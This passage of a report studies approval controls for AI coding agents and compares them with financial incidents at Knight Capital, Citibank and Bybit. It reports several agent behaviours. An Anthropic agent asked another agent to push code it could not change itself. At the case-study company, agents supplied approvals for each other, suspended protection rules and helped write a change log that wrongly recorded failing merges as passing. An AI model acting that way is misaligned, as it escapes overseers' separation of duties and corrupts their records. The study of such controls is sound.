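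Canceling approvals after each new revision protected the main branch but created extra work. From 28 September, GitHub canceled 106 approvals on 84 of 332 pull requests. In 29 cases, the new revision only brought in recent changes from the main branch. One engineer described approving an unchanged proposal again as "close to zero effort", so the second approval adds little evidence.

### Remedies at Bashi AI

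By the end of the study, the company was using only one of Manji's main remedies.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The merge script reads the required test on the exact revision | The script records a failed test as passing | In use |
| Agents have their own accounts | An agent's approval looks like a person's | Planned, not tested |
| Only approvals from named people count | One agent supplies the approval for another's work | Planned, not tested |
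| Only people can change protection settings | An agent suspends the rule it works under | Planned, not tested |
| Someone other than the person who pushed the latest revision must approve it | An approver alters the code at the last moment | Planned, not tested |
| The team decides which branches need evidence and protects them | Merges into working branches rest on old approvals | Planned, not tested |
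| A log records every change to the settings, with the reason | Emergency exceptions are hard to reconstruct | Proposed, not tested |
| The team repeats the check of past merges on a schedule | Nobody notices merges that escaped the rule | Manji ran it once |

Separate accounts are not enough, because on GitHub an account that can open a pull request can also review one. Manji therefore proposes listing only people as code owners and requiring approval from one of them. Agents could still comment and merge, but their approvals would not count toward this requirement.

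Requiring someone else to approve the latest revision might have blocked some of the 71 merges, since Manji's account had also made the final update. Manji has not tested whether GitHub treats such an update as a new push under that rule. The log of exceptions also needs care, because agents helped write the change log that Bashi AI already kept, and it listed the four merges of 1 October as passing. Manji says that records of decisions, too, are independent evidence only if they come through a channel that agents can't use.

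Even with all these remedies, each change would get only one approval. Manji's account opened two thirds of the pull requests that didn't come from the update bot. Manji had instructed the agents that wrote most of that work, so dual sign-off on it would require both of the other engineers every time. A team of three can probably do this only for its riskiest code.

The study covers one repository, and full enforcement lasted only two weeks. Manji directed the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to report and used Claude to help analyze the data and write the paper. No auditor has assessed the evidence. These are good reasons not to apply the 27% to other companies. But any team whose agents share its members' logins will produce the same kind of record.

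### How often people review agents' changes

Agents' pull requests in public GitHub projects often have no recorded human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 of them in projects with at least 100 stars. They found no recorded review for 61.4%, reviews only by AI agents for 22.7%, and some human participation for 15.9%. People were the only reviewers for 3.9% of all the pull requests. People probably review more changes than are recorded, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

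Agent authorship doesn't seem to explain the low figure. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was similar, at 30.1% for agents' work and 30.8% for people's. But 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a test, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. A team that counts every human comment as a review will therefore overestimate how much checking people do. Counting only the other human comments would still overestimate it, because the researchers' category for them includes remarks such as "thanks". The researchers did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes or measure how many defects the reviews caught.

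When people do review AI-written code, they may spend more effort on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect greater care or more problems to fix. In a survey of 239 practitioners for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most reported trusting AI-written pull requests less at first, but they checked them in largely the same ways as human-written ones.

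### Careful reviewers and unread actions

Turning off a protection setting is an action, so it never appears in the code that a reviewer reads. *From Delegation to Action Approval* compares how 203 developers reviewed agents' code with how they approved agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the sample is too small to rule out that careful code reviewers are substantially more careful when approving actions.

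Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to deployment and production settings without close review. But of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents, though the survey can't show what caused it.

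Although 83% of the developers said that agents had reduced their workload, 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. More than two thirds agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up. Half admitted that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long. Two developers in that position could easily both approve a change that neither understood.

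Half of the developers required additional human review for high-risk changes, but only 21% relied on another developer when they reviewed agents' code, and 12% relied on another AI tool. Only 20% logged or audited agents' actions. These figures are self-reported. A developer may also have good reason to approve a familiar, harmless action quickly.

In Bashi AI's records, merges rose from about 45 to 129 a week between the setup period and the later weeks, while the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours. Reviewing may have become a bottleneck, but the company changed its tests and merge process in the same weeks, so Manji doesn't attribute the delay to the approval rule. The measured time also includes work on changes that were not yet ready for review.

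### How larger teams divide the work

Anthropic (2026) reports in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* that it merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day in September. The September figure may be closer to a peak than an average, because the company's chart, as described in Willison's *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (2026), peaks at 30,401 on 9 September, after about 17,000 a day earlier that month. If a person spent one minute on each of 30,000 changes, review would take 500 hours a day, and requiring two human approvals would double that.

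Anthropic sorts its code by risk, according to *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* by Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer. Some entire codebases require strict human approval, while AI reviewers may approve changes elsewhere. Clinton puts Claude's share of the merged code at about 80%. Several AI reviewers, each with a narrow task, examine a pull request. The system logs every automated approval with the reasons for it, and people check a sample weighted toward riskier changes. A new AI reviewer starts by posting comments that need a person's approval, and staff test it by trying to get malicious changes past it.

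Clinton writes that the narrow reviewers "do not share biases and blindspots". The reviewers presumably all run on Claude, and if so, experiments give little support for this claim. In the study by Ganesh and colleagues, reviewers with different jobs grew more confident in code that still contained certain security flaws.

The company's results are encouraging but incomplete. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and Clinton estimates that the current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. A test on past incidents can also overstate how well a reviewer will catch new bugs if the team improved the reviewer by studying those incidents.

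A human reviewer did stop one agent's unexpected attempt to get around the company's separation of duties. The agent investigated incidents and could read logs, write documents and post messages, but it could not change code. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent on Slack to push a fix. Clinton concludes that an agent's permissions have to take account of the other agents it can reach.

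The Claude Code team has gone further in removing people from routine review. In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Cat Wu says that a code owner still reviews every critical change to the core of the product, while AI alone increasingly reviews the outer layers. The team began with human review of everything and, over more than six months, stopped requiring it for particular files once the AI reviewer seemed to catch all the issues there. When a change causes an incident, the team adds it to the tests for future versions of the reviewer.

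This is more careful than switching human review off. But the team can compare the AI reviewer only with problems that somebody has found, so an error that both the people and the AI missed doesn't count against the AI until it causes an incident. For the outer layers, the arrangement also falls short of the recommendation in Anthropic's own course, where separation of duties depends on a person's approval at the gate.

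Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe the goal as the least human review time that doesn't increase reverts (undone changes) or incidents. Counting reverts and incidents is a practical measure for faults that visibly break the product. It would work poorly for the refund limit, because customers who receive too much money have little reason to complain, and the code could run for months before anyone checked the totals.

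Additional AI reviews are not necessarily independent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on existing code. Repeated rounds may remove many defects that the reviewer can recognize, but they add little protection against a defect it consistently misses.

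At Honeycomb, which makes tools for monitoring software, merges on the busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74, according to *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. By June 2026, AI was writing at least 82.6% of new code. Incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes, so the risk per change seems to have stayed about the same, but customers experienced more incidents.

To keep incidents steady at that volume, a team would have to cut the risk per change by about 60%. If every incident came from a defect that a single approver had missed, and each approver missed 20% of defects, adding a second approver would achieve this only if the correlation between the two approvers' misses was about 0.25 or lower. The two Claude reviews in Song's experiment were more strongly correlated than that.

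Clinton also cites the software company Intercom, which approves 19% of its pull requests automatically. Its deployments doubled while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. This suggests that a company can approve some changes automatically and still become more reliable, but the figures don't separate the effect of automatic approval from that of other improvements.

### The case for ending human review

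In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should replace people as the mandatory reviewers of most code. He says agents can find defects, enforce a consistent style and explain changes to colleagues more cheaply than people can. He also thinks human review of AI-written code won't work, because people will approve plausible code without examining it closely and can't keep up with its volume. In his view, the benefit of human review no longer justifies the time and delay.

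Monperrus's argument about volume is strong. Anthropic could not have two people read 30,000 changes a day in any detail, and Honeycomb's experience suggests that smaller companies will face a milder form of the same problem. The survey answers also support his fear that approval will be superficial. His claim that agents review better has weaker support, because much of his evidence is about fixing known problems. An agent that can repair a bug it is told about may not notice the same bug in an unfamiliar change. Monperrus synthesizes earlier work and presents no new measurements of what human reviewers still add.

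He also calls agent reviews deterministic and auditable, but in Song's experiment Claude's results varied widely between reviews of the same work. Agents can leave detailed records, but at Bashi AI nobody could later tell who had decided to accept 71 changes. A team has to design its accounts and logs to make reviews auditable.

Monperrus acknowledges that under his proposal, an AI reviewer may silently approve a defect where an unsure person would speak up. He suggests requiring agreement among several agents, possibly based on different models. Adding agents helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and in Kohli's experiment nine models were equivalent to about two independent votes. Monperrus also acknowledges that a model may overlook the kind of vulnerability it tends to write, so he recommends reviewers that specialize in security. He warns that instructions hidden in code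 can manipulate an AI reviewer, a problem he says nobody has fully solved.

He keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code where a named person must answer for the decision. This is close to Anthropic's current practice, so the disagreement is mostly about where to draw the line. The reviews that Bashi AI's engineers found useful give one indication of where it should be. One engineer ran an agent's test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated system had passed it. An agent could also have rerun the test. The same engineer objected to a figure that would wrongly pass as valid, which came closer to requiring knowledge of the business. An agent has that knowledge only if somebody supplies it.

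Monperrus also makes an exception here and would keep human oversight for changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. The change to the refund code is an example, but a gate that sorts changes by risk may let it through without human review unless a person must approve every change to payment rules, however small it looks.

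## Incidents in which approvals were missing or failed together

In 2020, three people at Citibank approved a transaction that mistakenly paid lenders almost 900 million dollars. In 2025, three signers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a transfer that let thieves take about 1.5 billion dollars. At the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, nobody was required to check a software deployment that cost the firm 460 million dollars. A second person would probably have caught Knight's mistake, but another approver at Citibank or Bybit would have helped only if they had looked at something the others had not.

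### Knight Capital and the eighth server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on the servers that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On 1 August, when customers began using the new feature, seven servers worked properly. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched that old code on.

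The old code originally counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete. Knight moved the counting function in 2005 and never tested the old code again, so the eighth server kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost about 10 million dollars a minute.

This account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings and agreed to pay 12 million dollars. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under a rule on controls for firms with direct access to exchanges.

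No second technician reviewed the deployment. Knight had no written procedure requiring such a review for these servers, although other groups at the firm had written procedures. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" could have revealed the missed server and averted the loss. There was time for a check because Knight had installed the code in stages over several days.

The check would have had to cover the servers themselves. A colleague who reviewed only the new code, as in a pull request, might have questioned the reused setting but could not have seen that one server lacked the update. Checking only the servers on the technician's list of finished ones could also have missed it. A short program that compared the software on all eight servers would have been more reliable than either kind of review. A team with coding agents has the same gap if its two approvals cover a revision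 but nobody confirms that the revision is running everywhere it should be.

Knight had several layers of approval for its trading controls. A supervisory group reviewed the controls, a senior member of the business unit approved the group's work, and a compliance analyst was supposed to review that work twice a year. In March 2012, the chief executive signed an annual certification after receiving a report with certifications from eight senior employees. The certification should have stated that Knight's controls complied with the rule, but stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The chief executive didn't notice, and the employees' report contained a similar error.

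None of these reviews addressed whether the order-sending system might malfunction or whether deployments needed a check. Knight's first assessment mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which is a poor way to find missing ones. Later reviewers spent much of their time correcting that list. Having more people sign off would have added little as long as they all started from the same list.

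An automatic limit could have reduced the loss regardless of who had approved the code. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit that no system enforced. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold $3.15 billion of others. An internal system had also sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

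During the emergency, Knight's technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated the old code on those servers too. A second engineer might have objected, but every minute of discussion would have been expensive. The safe move was to disconnect the system, but Knight had no guidance on when to do that. The episode illustrates why permission to stop a system should be separate from permission to change its code.

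### Citibank and one belief about the software

Citibank administered a 1.8-billion-dollar loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, and Revlon decided to pay every lender the interest owed up to that day. In Citibank's loan software, the easiest and perhaps only way to do this was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan and send the principal, about 894 million dollars, to an internal account so that it would not leave the bank.

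Citibank required three people for such a transaction and called this "six-eye" approval. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), an employee of the contractor Wipro entered the payment, a Wipro team manager checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. The two managers' reviews amounted to dual sign-off.

By default, the software sent payments out of the bank. To keep the principal inside, the user had to redirect it in three fields, but all three people believed that one was enough. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't give the amount, and they were expecting the interest to go out. Citibank sent the lenders the full principal from its own funds, three years before it was due, and discovered the mistake the next day.

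The three people had different roles and worked for two different companies, which makes it harder for one dishonest person to arrange a payment. But this separation didn't lead them to understand the fields differently, so none of them provided an independent check against this error.

Unlike the refund error, where the written limit is wrong, the Citibank mistake happened even though the written instruction was right. Everyone understood the goal but misjudged what the software would do with their entry. Two AI approvers could fail in the same way if both had learned the same wrong meaning for a setting in a deployment tool. A better specification wouldn't help, because they would already agree on what was supposed to happen.

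Someone could have caught the error without knowing anything about the fields. Revlon had sent Citibank only the money for the interest, so comparing that sum with the total about to leave the bank would have shown a difference of roughly 894 million dollars. The software could have made this comparison and refused to pay out more than the borrower had supplied. A preview listing the amount for each lender might also have been enough. The team first heard about the transaction at around 4 p.m. and received Revlon's money at 4:54, which probably left little time for an unplanned check.

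Some lenders refused to return about 500 million dollars, and the trial judge ruled that they could keep it. The appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, partly because Revlon's poor condition, with its debt trading at 20% to 30% of face value, gave the lenders reason to suspect a mistake. Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* records settlements with all ten remaining lenders that December.

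The appeals court rejected the trial judge's legal conclusion but took most of its facts almost word for word from his opinion, and it noted that the great majority were not in dispute. The evidence about the approvers is therefore unusually reliable, especially since well-funded opponents had every reason to challenge it at trial.

### Bybit and the altered display

Bybit kept some of its ether, a cryptocurrency, in a "cold" wallet, which is meant to be harder to reach than the wallets used for daily business. Moving money out required signatures from three of six authorized people, according to Cyfrin's *Case study Bybit hack*. The signers viewed and approved each transfer in a web application from another company, Safe.

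On 21 February 2025, Bybit scheduled a routine transfer from one of its wallets. Attackers had already compromised a Safe developer's computer and altered Safe's application so that it worked normally except when Bybit moved money from this wallet. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the signers thought they were reviewing an ordinary internal transfer but were handing over control of the wallet. The attackers, whom investigators identified as North Korea's Lazarus Group, then emptied it. In its statement that day, Bybit (2025) put the loss at more than 400,000 units of ether and a related token.

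The approvers all relied on the same display. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, wrote that all the signers had seen the altered page, which showed the correct address, according to Kitco's *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025). The attackers didn't have to bribe anyone or steal three keys. Requiring a fourth signature, or all six, would have made no difference if every signer had relied on the same page. The three signatures were genuine and covered the same transaction, so a program like the one Manji used to check merges at Bashi AI would have found nothing wrong with the approvals.

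The signers approved transactions on separate devices, which can show some of the data about to be signed, so they had a second place to check. Zhou, who signed last, said he had checked the web address and the destination on the page but "didn't check fully". CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that he did not verify the transaction on his signing device.

Even a careful signer might have missed the change. Rivas and his coauthors show that the real and altered transactions would have looked similar on such a device, because a person could not read much of the data. One value was unusual for a transfer from this wallet, but it had also appeared in a legitimate Bybit transaction the month before. The second source of evidence was therefore of limited use to the signers, just as correct financial tables were of limited use to the small AI models that Zheng and colleagues tested.

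Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed policies before it goes through, which they think might have prevented the theft. One policy could allow this wallet to send money only to a short list of Bybit's own addresses. They also argue that Bybit used a more flexible wallet than it needed. A simpler one, limited to ordinary transfers, would have had no function for handing over control, so the signers could not have approved a handover. Similarly, if a deployment agent cannot change access rights, its approvers do not have to catch attempts to change them.

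Bybit also had an AI system for detecting risky transactions, but it did not stop this one. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, the system was probably not meant to monitor Safe's web page or its developers' computers. An expert interviewed for the article said that transactions may look normal when an attacker gains access through deception. The AI system was a different kind of checker from the signers, but that was of little use if it did not monitor the part that had changed.

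The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* describes an interim report by the security firm Sygnia, which traced the attack to Safe and had so far found no compromise of Bybit's own systems. DL News reports that a separate investigation by Verichains reached the same conclusion and that Safe confirmed Sygnia's findings. Bybit could therefore have lost the money even if its own systems were fully secure, because its approvers relied on a supplier's systems.

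Attackers had used a similar altered display in October 2024 to take about 50 million dollars from another cryptocurrency business, Radiant Capital, according to CertiK. By August 2026, Bybit had recovered only about 48.4 million dollars, or roughly 3% of its loss, and another 30.5 million was frozen (Bybit, 2026). A team can undo many bad software changes, but a change that releases money may be impossible to reverse, so checking it beforehand is more valuable.

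### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026. During one, customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts, and more than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector. Amazon blamed that outage on "a software code deployment". On 10 March, the company's retail technology teams met to discuss recent incidents, and the *Financial Times* reported that internal documents had linked some of them to AI tools.

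Amazon disputes much of that reporting. The table gives both accounts as they appear in two *Fortune* articles, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) and *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

| Question | Press reports of internal documents | Amazon's public position |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute to the outages? | A draft named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months; someone removed the reference before the meeting | Only one of the incidents involved AI tools |
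| What went wrong? | Staff were using AI in ways for which the company had not fully established safeguards | In the incident involving AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki; AI wrote none of the code involved in any incident |
| Was the meeting unusual? | It was mandatory and included a "deep dive" into the outages | It was a regular weekly operations meeting |
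| Did approval rules change? | Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes; critical parts of the site would get "controlled friction" | The company introduced no such requirement |

Some of these statements are compatible, because an engineer who asks an agent for advice and then personally writes the code has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. The reference may have been deleted because Amazon wanted to play down the role of AI, or because the draft overstated it.

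The two accounts of the sign-off rule are harder to reconcile. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents the requirement as already in force. Rogelberg describes an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, about using the meeting partly to introduce more safeguards. Treadwell may have announced a plan that the company then dropped or narrowed, which would explain both the email and the denial, but these reports don't confirm this. It is safest to treat the rule as a reported plan until better evidence appears.

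It is also unclear how many approvals the reported rule would have required. The Decoder notes that Amazon already had ordinary code review. AI-assisted changes would have had dual sign-off if a senior engineer had to approve them in addition to the usual reviewer, but only one approval if the senior engineer replaced that reviewer.

The Decoder mentions reports that Amazon's AI coding tools may have contributed to two outages at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon's statement that AWS was not involved refers only to the retail incidents from the March meeting, so it neither confirms nor refutes those reports. Counting the cloud outages together with the retail incidents would make the evidence about either look stronger than it is.

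Amazon attributes only one of the incidents partly to AI. Even if the company is right on every disputed point, an engineer in that incident relied on advice that an agent had taken from an old wiki page. Amazon's explanation, as Roytburg quotes it, does not mention a reviewer. A senior engineer who asked the agent the same question, or read the same wiki, would probably have got the same wrong answer. One who knew the current system, or checked the advice against its live settings, might have caught the error.

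A rule that applies only to AI-written code would not have covered this incident because, according to Amazon, a person wrote the code. A rule for AI-assisted changes would have covered it only if the engineer had disclosed the agent's advice. A team could avoid depending on that disclosure by requiring a second approval for any change to checkout or payments. The reported "controlled friction" for the most critical parts of the site seems closer to this approach than a rule based on the engineer's seniority.

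### Failures that leave no report

Citibank and Bybit show that several people can follow an approval rule correctly, with separate accounts and roles, and still all be wrong for the same reason. One well-documented case is enough to establish that this happens, and the Radiant theft makes it unlikely that the Bybit theft was a freak event.

Neither case shows how often such failures happen. The judge at the Citibank trial regarded the bank's error as essentially unprecedented, but Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) counts five mistaken wire transfers of hundreds of millions of dollars each that had become public since 2014. Calculating a rate would also require the number of large transfers that banks made correctly and the number of mistakes that never became public, including those that banks had little reason to announce because the customer quickly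 returned the money.

Successful approvals are even less visible. If a checker at Citibank notices a wrong field, a colleague corrects it and the payment goes out as planned, so no court hears of it. Suppose one office makes 100 serious mistakes and its approvers stop 99 of them, while another office makes a single serious mistake and its approvers miss it. The public learns of one mistake at each office, although approval was very valuable in the first and worthless in the second. The Citibank case is therefore no evidence that six-eye approval is useless in general.

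Investigators' judgments about what would have helped also need some caution, because investigators already know the cause, and it is much easier to name the right check after an accident than before. The SEC wrote that a double-check "could have" revealed the missed server, and Rivas and colleagues are similarly careful about their policy service. Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system and added a check of the test data to a list, but it did not look at whether its other systems could send bad orders. The SEC criticized this as preventing only "the exact problem at hand" from happening again.

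A team that adds one approval for each past accident is likely to repeat Knight's error. It would learn more by also recording which changes its approvers reject and why, since regulators, courts and reporters almost never see those cases.
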